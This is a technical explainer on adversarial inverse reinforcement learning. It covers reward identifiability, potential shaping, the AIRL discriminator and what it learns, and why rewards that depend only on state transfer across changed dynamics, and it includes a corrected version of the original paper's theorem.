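# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and rewards that depend only on state

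## Rewards, demonstrations and why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that uses demonstrations of an expert's behaviour to infer the reward function the expert is optimising. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to obtain rewards that still lead to good behaviour after the environment changes.

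Even a perfect record of an expert's actions does not reveal the expert's true reward, because many different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. Any of these rewards will reproduce the behaviour in the original environment, but they can lead to different behaviour in an environment that works differently. AIRL tries to address this by making the learned reward depend only on the current state and learning a separate term for whatever else is needed to explain the behaviour.

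### Decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics T(s'|s,a), the rule that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state s_0 generates a trajectory s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

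r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + γ² r(s_2,a_2) + …

The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

This ordinary problem always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Such a policy is poor evidence about the reward, because it shows which action is best in a state and nothing about the margin. AIRL and most of the theory around it therefore assume an agent that also receives a bonus for randomness. At every step the agent collects r(s,a) plus the entropy of its policy in that state,

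H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient called the temperature can multiply the entropy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that raising it flattens the policy and that sending it to zero brings back the ordinary problem. Here the temperature is 1.

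Two functions describe the solution. The soft value V(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards and entropy bonuses from state s onwards. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the corresponding total once the agent has committed itself to action a. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

The optimal policy follows from them:

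π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) = exp A(s,a)

The difference A = Q − V is the soft advantage.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials, V(s), is the maximum of the objective the agent faces in state s. The agent chooses a distribution m over actions to maximise Σ_a m(a) [Q(s,a) − log m(a)]. Substituting Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π*(a|s) turns this into V(s) − Σ_a m(a) log(m(a)/π*(a|s)). The subtracted sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when m = π*. So π* is the best choice, and the maximum is V(s).

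Suppose an agent can take two actions in a state, with Q-values 1 and 0. Then V = log(e + 1), about 1.31, and the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. An observer who knows these frequencies can recover the difference between the Q-values exactly, since log π*(a|s) − log π*(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). But Q-values of 101 and 100 would give the same frequencies, so the policy doesn't determine the level of the Q-values in each state.

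### The inverse problem

IRL infers the reward r from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues trace this problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists who estimated utility functions from observed choices in the 1970s. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early machine-learning treatment, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

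For an agent without the entropy bonus, the set of rewards that fit a given behaviour is very large. It always includes a constant reward, which makes every action optimal. The entropy bonus rules out a constant reward when the demonstrator clearly favours some actions, because an agent with that reward would choose uniformly at random. This is part of the appeal of maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumes an entropy-regularised expert. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Fu and colleagues also use it, treating IRL as the maximum-likelihood problem of finding the reward under which the demonstrated trajectories are most probable.

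Behavioural cloning skips the reward and copies the policy, using supervised learning to fit a map from states to the expert's actions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that when data are scarce, small errors carry the learner into states that the expert never visited, where its errors grow. IRL avoids this problem by evaluating whole trajectories, but it requires solving a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly during fitting. Ho and Ermon ask why anyone who only wants imitation should do this extra computation, and the objection seems fair when the environment does not change.

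Learning a reward is useful because it can still guide behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose an observer has watched a commuter drive to work across the same bridge every morning. If the bridge closes, the observed turns no longer help, but an observer who knows that the commuter wants to reach the office can still rank the remaining routes. Cao and colleagues connect this with the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to the old rules mispredicts the new behaviour. Ng and Russell made the general claim that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In AIRL's setting, demonstrations come from a training environment, and an engineer then optimises the learned reward afresh in a test environment with different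 dynamics. This requires the true reward or something close enough to it, and a reward that merely fits the demonstrations may not be enough.

### Potential shaping

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes one family of equivalent rewards. For any function Φ of the state, called a "potential", adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s' leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

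The proof is a telescoping sum. Over the first N steps of a trajectory the added terms come to

Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Both terms have the same power of γ, so they cancel. This leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), and the first term goes to zero as N grows if Φ is bounded. If episodes end, the terminal state must have zero potential so that this term still vanishes. The remaining term, −Φ(s_0), depends only on where the agent started, so the returns of all trajectories from s_0 shift by the same amount and their ranking is preserved. The entropy bonuses do not change either, so the soft V and Q both fall by Φ(s), and the advantage and the policy do not change.

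The added rewards cancel over a loop. With no discounting and potentials of 0, 5 and 2 on three states, for example, one lap earns +5, −3 and −2, which sum to zero. If a designer gave the +5 for progress but forgot the deductions, an agent could gain reward by driving in circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) develop the idea from the requirement that an added reward must not give a net gain for completing a cycle.

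Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the decision process, any addition to the reward that does not have the shaping form can make the optimal policy suboptimal in some process. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is an exception, though it does change an entropy-regularised agent's policy, since it works like a change of temperature. The converse concerns additions that preserve the optimal policy under any dynamics, whereas someone who has watched an expert in one environment needs to know which rewards fit the behaviour under that environment's dynamics.

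### How much one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues answer it exactly for finitely many states and actions. Their Theorem 1 takes a policy π that gives every action positive probability, a discount factor below 1, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

r_v(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')

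At most one such reward exists, because taking the logarithm of π = exp(Q − V) and solving for r gives only this formula. Conversely, an agent with reward r_v has value function v. Substituting v into the first soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), and the second equation then returns v(s) because the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one, so v solves the equations. To exclude any other solution V, Cao and colleagues consider the state where V − v is largest. The equations imply that this difference is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest value of V − v cannot be negative, so V = v.

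Counting also gives the size of the ambiguity. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown entries. The policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves one unknown per state, the value v(s). In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, a perfectly known policy supplies 48 numbers for 64 unknowns. Only one of the remaining 16 unknowns is harmless, because it corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward.

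In a two-state example, an agent in state L or R can either stay or move to the other state. Its actions always succeed, γ = 0.9, and it chooses each action half the time. The table gives two rewards that fit this behaviour perfectly.

| State and action | Reward if v(L) = 0, v(R) = 0 | Reward if v(L) = 0, v(R) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| L, move to R | −0.69 | −1.59 |
| R, stay | −0.69 | −0.59 |
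| R, move to L | −0.69 | 0.31 |

Under the reward in the first column, the agent is indifferent because its actions do not affect the reward it receives. Under the second, it prefers being in R, but moving there gives 0.9 less reward than staying, which exactly offsets the discounted advantage of being in R. No number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards. However, the second reward has to differ between staying and moving, so AIRL excludes it by restricting rewards to depend only on state.

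Setting v = 0 makes the reward log π(a|s), the log of the observed policy. Optimising this reward returns the same policy under any dynamics, so it has no advantage over a copy of the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a statistical counterpart, that entropy-regularised IRL over rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. IRL can therefore learn a reward that contains no more information than the policy.

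Theorem 1 and potential shaping describe nearly the same thing. If r_v and r_w both fit the policy, their difference is u(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) u(s'), where u = v − w. This is the shaping term for Φ = −u, averaged over the next state. The average depends on the training dynamics T, which causes problems only when the dynamics change.

If the reward can also depend on the next state, even more rewards fit the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that a soft-optimal policy determines such a reward up to potential shaping and "S'-redistribution", which is any change that preserves the average reward of each state and action. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 10 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 10 from the reward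 for the other doesn't affect behaviour. An ordinary optimal policy is compatible with still more rewards, because it remains optimal if the reward of an action the expert never takes is lowered by any amount.

This ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy and the dynamics exactly, as long enough observation would allow. The ambiguity also extends beyond small finite problems, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to general state and action spaces. To recover the true reward, an observer has to restrict which rewards are allowed or watch the expert under a second set of conditions.

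### Adversarial training

AIRL takes its training procedure from generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other. In imitation learning, one model is the policy and the other is a discriminator D(s,a), a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better distinguish the expert's pairs from the policy's and updating the policy, by reinforcement learning, to produce more pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The procedure needs sampled trajectories but no formula for the dynamics. *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives the best possible discriminator for a fixed policy as D = d_E / (d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy produce the pair.

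Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against an unrestricted discriminator to bring the policy's distribution of state-action pairs as close as possible to the expert's. Once the two distributions match, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair they contain. Fu and colleagues consider this constant output unsuitable as a reward because it ranks no action above another. They therefore give AIRL's discriminator a special form from which one can still extract a reward at the end of training.

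## The single-step discriminator and why it learns an advantage

In its simplest form, AIRL's discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the policy in training and f, the "score", is a function that a neural network learns. The network doesn't have to learn π(a|s), because the policy supplies that number directly. In the full algorithm f has two parts, a reward term and a shaping term. The unsplit score already imitates well, but it turns out to be a poor reward to carry to another environment.

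### From trajectories to single steps

The form comes from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to whole trajectories. The best discriminator for a trajectory τ is p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p is the expert's density and q the policy's. Adversarial networks usually learn this fraction directly because most generators provide no way to compute q. A policy gives the probability of each of its actions, so q can be computed. Finn and colleagues therefore insert the known q(τ) and learn only the expert's density, which they model as exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is a learned cost and Z a normalising constant. Setting f(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z gives the formula above, with a trajectory in place of a state-action pair.

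With this discriminator, the best f(τ) is the log of the expert's density, whatever the current policy is. Finn and colleagues also proved that training the discriminator amounts to guided cost learning, an earlier IRL algorithm. That algorithm estimates Z by importance sampling, drawing trajectories from a policy one can run and reweighting them. The discriminator's best Z is that estimate. At that Z, the discriminator's gradient equals the gradient of maximum-likelihood IRL, and the policy's loss is its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant.

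Fu and colleagues call the trajectory version GAN-GCL. They report that it learned very poorly in their experiments and attribute this to high variance. *f-IRL* (2020) also says that a density ratio over trajectories is too noisy to estimate well. Errors accumulate because the log-odds of a trajectory is a sum over all its steps. Each demonstration also supplies only one training example. With 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, a trajectory classifier gets 50 expert examples and a single-step classifier gets 50,000, although neighbouring steps are correlated.

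Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out how the single-step form follows from the trajectory form. The expert model and the policy share the same starting distribution and the same dynamics, so these factors cancel in the ratio of their densities. The log-odds that remain are

Σ_t [f(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t)] + constant.

AIRL uses one term of this sum as the log-odds of a single step. Kang stresses that this is a local substitute, not the trajectory classifier reduced to one step, because a true single-step classifier would have to account for every time and history that can produce the pair. The difference affects what f learns before training converges.

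### The policy's reward

The policy's reward for a pair is log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the denominators cancel:

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = log(exp f(s,a) / π(a|s)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy in state s. A policy that maximises the sum of these rewards therefore solves the entropy-regularised problem with reward function f. The optimal policy is exp A_f, where A_f is the soft advantage under f. Gleave and Toyer point out that the reward is the sum of two common objectives for adversarial networks, log D and −log(1 − D), which have the same fixed point.

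In the background section of the original AIRL paper, Fu and colleagues use the opposite sign and have the policy maximise log(1 − D) − log D, which is the loss that Finn and colleagues minimise. The AIRL paper's algorithm listing and appendix use the same sign as here.

### Matching the gradient of maximum likelihood

AIRL's claim to be an IRL algorithm, and not only an imitation method, rests on an argument in the paper's appendix. Fu and colleagues start from a model that gives a trajectory the probability

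p_θ(τ) ∝ p(s_0) Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) exp r_θ(s_t,a_t),

where θ stands for the parameters of the reward, and they leave out discounting. The gradient of the demonstrations' average log-probability is

E_demo[Σ_t ∂r_θ(s_t,a_t)] − E_{p_θ}[Σ_t ∂r_θ(s_t,a_t)].

The first term raises the reward of what the expert did. The second comes from the normalising constant and lowers the reward of what the model predicts an agent would do. The gradient is therefore zero when the expert's behaviour and the predicted behaviour match on average.

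Sampling from p_θ would require solving a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. The importance-sampled version instead draws pairs from another distribution μ and weights each by p_θ,t(s,a)/μ_t(s,a), where p_θ,t and μ_t give the pair's frequency at time t under each distribution. An early policy may rarely visit the states the expert visits, which would make the weights vary wildly, so Fu and colleagues build μ from both the current policy and a rough density estimate fitted to the demonstrations.

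The discriminator minimises the usual classification loss, −log D on expert pairs and −log(1 − D) on the policy's pairs. The direction in which it changes θ is

Σ_t { E_demo[∂f] − E_μ[ exp f / (½ exp f + ½ π) · ∂f ] },

with μ now an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. Let ρ_π,t(s) be the frequency with which the policy is in state s at time t. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by ρ_π,t(s) turns it into an importance weight whose numerator is exp f(s,a) · ρ_π,t(s). The expression then has the same form as the likelihood gradient, with f in the place of r_θ, and the two agree if this numerator equals p_θ,t(s,a). According to Fu and colleagues, this happens when the policy is optimal for the current f.

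Optimality alone is not enough, however. In episodes of fixed length, adding 1 to every score changes neither the optimal policy nor p_θ, but it multiplies the numerator by e. The two agree only if exp f equals the optimal policy itself, which means f must already be its own soft advantage. Gleave and Toyer explicitly assume this in their version of the theorem, along with deterministic dynamics and no discounting. Under these assumptions, D is 1/2 for every pair, and twice the discriminator's gradient is E_demo[Σ_t ∂f] − E_π[Σ_t ∂f]. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024), which presents a variant of AIRL with a learned transition model, also assumes that f is the soft-optimal advantage at the current iteration.

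The other two assumptions matter as well. If f is the advantage of some reward r_θ, then f and r_θ differ by a shaping term. Without discounting, that term telescopes over a trajectory, leaving only terms for the first and last states. These are the same for expert and policy if they share a starting distribution and a final state. With discounting, the shaping term doesn't cancel in the discriminator's loss, because the loss weights all time steps equally. Gleave and Toyer observe that practitioners routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems anyway.

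Random transitions cause a problem earlier, in the likelihood model itself, because p_θ gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 or −10 with equal probability. The model gives the gamble a weight of ½e^10 + ½e^−10, about 11,000, and the sure reward a weight of e^5, about 148, so it predicts that the agent gambles 99% of the time. A soft-optimal agent compares the expected rewards, 0 for the gamble and 5 for the sure reward, and takes the sure reward 99% of the time.

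A score f is its own soft advantage exactly when Σ_a exp f(s,a) = 1 in every state, and nothing in the discriminator enforces this condition. It can hold at the start, for example if the policy is uniform over k actions and f is −log k everywhere, but the first update will usually break it. Gleave and Toyer therefore treat their theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) makes the stricter claim that the gradients coincide only if the policy also matches the expert's distribution. The two positions are compatible if the discriminator reaches its optimum for each policy, as adversarial theory usually assumes, because an optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere only when the expert and policy produce the same distribution of state-action pairs.

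The gradient argument therefore shows that the right answer is a resting point of the algorithm. It doesn't show that the algorithm gets there.

### The best score for a fixed policy

What f learns along the way follows from the best possible discriminator for a fixed policy, d_E / (d_E + d_π). Its odds are d_E/d_π, and the odds of AIRL's discriminator are exp f / π. Setting them equal gives

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log(d_E(s,a) / d_π(s,a)).

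Arenz and Neumann use the score in this form. Each pair frequency is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action, d(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s), a factorisation that *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) also applies to the density ratio. The policy's action probabilities cancel, which leaves

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)).

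The best single-step score is the log-probability of the expert's action plus a correction for the state. The correction is positive in states the expert visits more often than the policy does and negative in states the expert visits less often. It arises from scoring single steps instead of whole trajectories, since the best trajectory-level score does not depend on the policy.

This example uses the earlier two-state environment with a different expert. From either state, the expert chooses L next with probability 0.8, so it spends 80% of its time there. The current policy chooses each state half the time.

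| State and action | Expert's log-probability | Best score against the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| L, stay | −0.22 | 0.25 |
| L, move to R | −1.61 | −1.14 |
| R, stay | −1.61 | −2.53 |
| R, move to L | −0.22 | −1.14 |

The score for staying in L is above zero, so it cannot be the logarithm of a probability. The other scores don't match the logarithms of the expert's probabilities either. The expert is four times as likely to move from R to L as from L to R, yet both moves score −1.14.

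A policy trained to the optimum on these scores overshoots. If the current policy is in L with frequency p, the next one, without discounting, chooses L and R in the ratio 0.8²/p to 0.2²/(1 − p). Starting from p = 0.5, this gives 94% for L. L is then over-visited, so the discriminator lowers the scores for L, and the next optimum is 50% again. The policy keeps alternating between these two values and never settles at 80%, even though the discriminator is perfect each time and the policy is optimal for the current f. A discount factor of 0.99 damps the swings slowly.

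Papers disagree about what AIRL minimises. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) substitutes the optimal discriminator into the policy's reward, which becomes log d_E − log d_π. Its average under the policy is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy's pairs from the expert's (the "reverse" divergence), so the paper concludes that AIRL minimises this divergence. Arenz and Neumann object that AIRL's policy update solves a different problem. A standard adversarial update would hold the whole discriminator fixed, including the old policy inside it, while AIRL holds only f fixed and lets −log π change with the new policy.

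They also argue that this makes AIRL safer, because any policy that improves on the current one under the fixed f must also reduce the reverse divergence, however large the step. The two-state example contradicts this. Going from 94% back to 50% is the best possible improvement under the current f, but it raises the reverse divergence from 0.16 to 0.45. The bound behind the claim subtracts the divergence between whole trajectories, which is summed over their steps. The paper's objective subtracts only the average per step, so it penalises large changes too little. Moderate policy updates still seem necessary.

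Fu and colleagues met a related problem in practice. During training, a reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies and explain behaviour only near the current policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on that reward later. They partly counter this by also training the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations.

### At convergence

Once the policy matches the expert, the state frequencies agree and the correction disappears:

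f*(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A*(s,a),

where A* is the expert's soft advantage under its true reward. The discriminator now outputs 1/2 for every pair, just as in GAIL, but here an output of 1/2 means exp f = π_E, so the score still ranks actions when the classifier no longer can. Kang lists what this result takes for granted. The policy must have actually reached the expert's, the network must be able to represent the best score, and the equation covers only pairs that the expert produces. On other pairs the demonstrations put no constraint on f.

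Kang also notes that f* is the log of the expert's choice probabilities, which econometricians have long estimated directly from observed choices. Adversarial training is a way to estimate it in large problems by interacting with the environment. The econirl documentation page *IRL Identification Boundaries*, which covers what different IRL estimators recover, describes the advantage as "not yet the reward".

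The advantage works as a reward in the training environment. It is the reward that Cao and colleagues' theorem gives for v = 0, so its soft value is zero in every state and optimising it returns the expert's policy. With the entropy bonus included, copying the expert earns exactly zero at each step and any deviation earns less. Since all states have the same value, the reward gives the agent no incentive to reach a goal.

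What the score has absorbed is visible when the advantage is written out in full:

A*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V*(s') − V*(s).

The training dynamics T enter through the average over next states and again through V*, the value of acting optimally under T. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily "entangled". If the true reward depends only on the state, r is the same for every action in s, and the scores of two actions a and b differ by

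γ Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] V*(s').

In that case, the learned score is higher for one action than another only because of where the two actions led in the training environment.

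## Why a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change

The advantage that AIRL's unsplit score learns contains the training dynamics, so it may mislead an agent elsewhere. Fu and colleagues call a reward without this defect "disentangled". In their Definition 5.1, a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every T in the set. For an entropy-regularised agent this is equivalent to

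Q_{r',T}(s,a) = Q_{r,T}(s,a) − f(s)

for some function f of the state, because shifting all the Q-values in a state by the same amount does not change the action probabilities.

The definition's strictness depends on the set of dynamics it covers. If the set contains only the training dynamics, every reward that fits the expert's policy qualifies, including the log of the policy. If it contains all dynamics, r' has to work as well as r in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. The definition is binary, so a reward that leads to even slightly worse behaviour fails it. Fu and colleagues mention that one could add a notion of suboptimality, but leave this to future work. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses the original definition.

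### Swapping two actions

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem using three states, S, A and B. In S the agent can take action a, which leads to A, or action b, which leads to B. From A and B the only action leads back to S. The true reward depends only on the current state and is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. There is no discounting. The best policy is to take a on every visit to S, which earns 1 every two steps.

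A second reward, r', depends on the action taken in S rather than on visiting A or B. It gives +1 for taking a in S, −1 for taking b in S, and 0 in A and B. The agent gets the same total per lap, one step earlier, so the best policy is the same. r' is the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. Taking a in S gives 0 + Φ(A) − Φ(S) = 1, and returning from A gives 1 + Φ(S) − Φ(A) = 0. An entropy-regularised expert also behaves identically under the two rewards, so demonstrations from this environment can't be used to distinguish them. In episodes that end back in S, for example, the Q-values of a and b differ by 2 under both rewards, so the expert takes action a 88% of the time.

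If the destinations are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the agent should take b under the true reward. But r' still gives +1 for a, so an agent trained on r' takes a, visits B on every lap and loses 1 of true reward each time. With the entropy bonus, it visits B on 88% of laps. Copying the expert's policy would give the same result.

A smaller change in the dynamics does less damage. Suppose each action leads to the other action's destination with probability ε. Under the true reward, the Q-values of a and b then differ by 2(1 − 2ε), so with ε = 0.1 a soft-optimal agent chooses action a 83% of the time. An agent trained on r' still chooses it 88% of the time. This difference violates Definition 5.1, although the agent loses very little. Without the entropy bonus, an agent trained on r' makes the right choice until ε exceeds ½.

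### How the old destination gets into the reward

Fu and colleagues also give a general version for deterministic dynamics, where T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to. A learner whose reward can depend on the state and action can represent the shaped reward

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s).

The T in this formula is the training environment's transition function, and it stays in the reward when an engineer uses the reward in another environment. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) uses the same construction to explain why rewards from adversarial imitation learning depend on the dynamics: in a new environment, T(s,a) may not be the state the agent reaches.

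Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error under new dynamics T':

r̂(s,a) = [r(s,a) + γΦ(T'(s,a)) − Φ(s)] + γ[Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a))].

The first bracket is the true reward with shaping that suits the new environment, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The second is the difference in potential between the old destination and the new one. In the three-state example, it adds 2 to the reward for a and subtracts 2 from the reward for b, which reverses the agent's choice.

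The error is zero for any action that still leads to the same state, or to a different state with the same potential Φ. Fu and colleagues write that once the dynamics differ, r̂ no longer belongs to the class of shaped versions of r. That is slightly too strong, because r̂ stays in the class if the change only replaces next states with others of equal potential. But an engineer can't count on this, because the demonstrations don't determine Φ.

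The same problem arises when transitions are random. Cao and colleagues note that in a fixed environment one can replace a reward F(s,a,s') with its average over next states, which is a function of s and a alone. The average uses the training environment's transition probabilities, so the new reward also depends on the training dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues describe the deterministic case in an appendix on restricted classes of reward, without discussing AIRL. Restricting a reward to states and actions generally rules out some potential shaping, but it rules out none in a deterministic environment, because "a dependence on s' can be satisfied by a". In a given state, the action determines the next state, so a function of the state and action can replace a function of the next state as long as the dynamics stay the same.

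The problem disappears if the shaping term remains a function of the next state:

r''(s,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In the three-state example, this gives +1 for moving from S to A, whichever action the agent takes. The table lists the total reward for one lap under each of the three reward functions.

| Environment and action in S | State visited | True reward | Shaping written with the action (r') | Shaping written with the next state (r'') |
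|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, a | A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Training, b | B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped, a | B | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Swapped, b | A | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Both shaped rewards use the same potential and agree on every transition in the training environment, but only the one written in terms of the action fails after the swap. The failure therefore comes from how the reward represents the shaping, not from shaping itself. Gleave and Toyer list potential shaping among the differences between rewards that can be ignored because they never change the optimal policy. This is true across environments only if the shaping term still depends on the actual next state.

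### Does a disentangled reward have to depend only on state?

Fu and colleagues conclude in Theorem 5.2 that a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. They restrict the learned reward to states because of this result and Theorem 5.1, which gives conditions under which a state-only reward is disentangled.

The appendix adds the assumption that the true reward depends only on state. The theorem needs this assumption because a true reward that also depends on the action, such as one that penalizes fuel use, is still trivially disentangled with respect to itself.

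Fu and colleagues set out to prove that whenever r' can depend on the action or the next state, some dynamics will change its optimal policy. Their proof is the three-state example, in which one action-dependent reward fails. The example doesn't show that every such reward fails, and it doesn't include a reward that depends on the next state.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call dynamics "trivial" when every action in a state gives the same probabilities for the next state. Under trivial dynamics, if the true reward depends only on state, all actions in a state have the same Q-value, and a soft-optimal agent chooses among them uniformly. Under a reward r'(s,a), the Q-values of two actions a and b differ by exactly r'(s,a) − r'(s,b), since the future is the same after both. So r' produces the same uniform policy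 only if it does not depend on the action.

When all actions have the same effect, the agent loses no true reward by choosing the wrong one, so this argument shows that the definition is violated but not that the agent does worse. A small change to the dynamics makes it do worse as well. Suppose r' gives a higher reward for a than for b, the true reward is not the same in every state, and b is slightly more likely than a to lead to a better state. The agent should now take b, but if the difference in probability is small enough, an agent trained on r' still prefers a.

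Theorem 5.2 is false as stated for rewards that can depend on the next state. The reward r'' above is a counterexample whenever Φ is not constant. It depends on s', yet by the shaping theorem it has the same optimal policy as r under every dynamics. Subtracting Φ(s) from the soft Q-function of r gives the soft Q-function of r'', which is the relation that Theorem 5.2 assumes, with f = Φ.

Fu and colleagues make the same slip in the main text of the AIRL paper. They claim that a shaped reward r̂(s,a,s') with non-zero Φ always stops being policy-invariant between some pairs of environments. Their supporting example uses a reward r̂(s,a) instead, for which the claim is correct unless Φ is constant.

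### A corrected version

The definition is equivalent to requiring that r' equal the true reward plus a shaping term written with the next state. This equivalence holds for entropy-regularised agents with a discount factor below 1 and at least two actions, and the true reward need not be state-only. The shaping theorem shows that any r' of this form satisfies the definition. The other direction resembles Ng, Harada and Russell's converse and follows from Cao and colleagues' description of the rewards that fit a single policy.

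Suppose r' and r have the same soft-optimal policy under all dynamics, and let F = r' − r. Cao and colleagues' result implies that for any dynamics T there is a potential Φ_T such that, for every state s and action a, F(s,a,s') and γΦ_T(s') − Φ_T(s) have the same average over next states s' drawn from T.

First take the dynamics in which every action leaves the agent where it is. Here F(s,a,s) = −(1 − γ)Φ_T(s) for every action a. The left side therefore does not depend on the action, and one can define a single potential

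Φ(s) = −F(s,a,s) / (1 − γ).

Next, change the effect of one action in one state, so that a leads from s to another state y. The other actions in s still leave the agent in s, and all actions in y still leave it in y. The potential for these new dynamics must then equal Φ(s) in s and Φ(y) in y, so the equation for action a becomes

F(s,a,y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(s).

The choice of s, a and y was arbitrary, so F is a shaping term throughout.

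If r and r' both depend only on states and actions, the term γΦ(s') cannot vary with the next state. Φ must then be constant, so r' can differ from r only by a constant.

The corrected theorem also implies that if the true reward depends on the action, no state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics. The difference between the two rewards would have to be a shaping term, and no shaping term depends on the action. In the fuel example, a state-only reward cannot penalize fuel use, so some change in the dynamics will make the agent behave differently from one with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states keeps destinations under the old dynamics out of it, but also excludes any part of the true reward that depends on the action.

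### Why next-state rewards are not a complete solution

Letting the learned reward depend freely on s, a and s' does not guarantee that it will still work when the dynamics change. A designer who starts from the true reward can safely add shaping in the next-state form. An IRL algorithm does not start from the true reward, however, and besides shaping, the demonstrations also permit S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different next states while preserving their average.

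When the dynamics change, some state-action pairs can have different next-state probabilities in the two environments. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that S'-redistribution in the first environment can simultaneously give all such pairs any chosen average rewards in the second. The proof treats each pair's two next-state distributions as vectors. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so one can always choose rewards that have a prescribed average under each.

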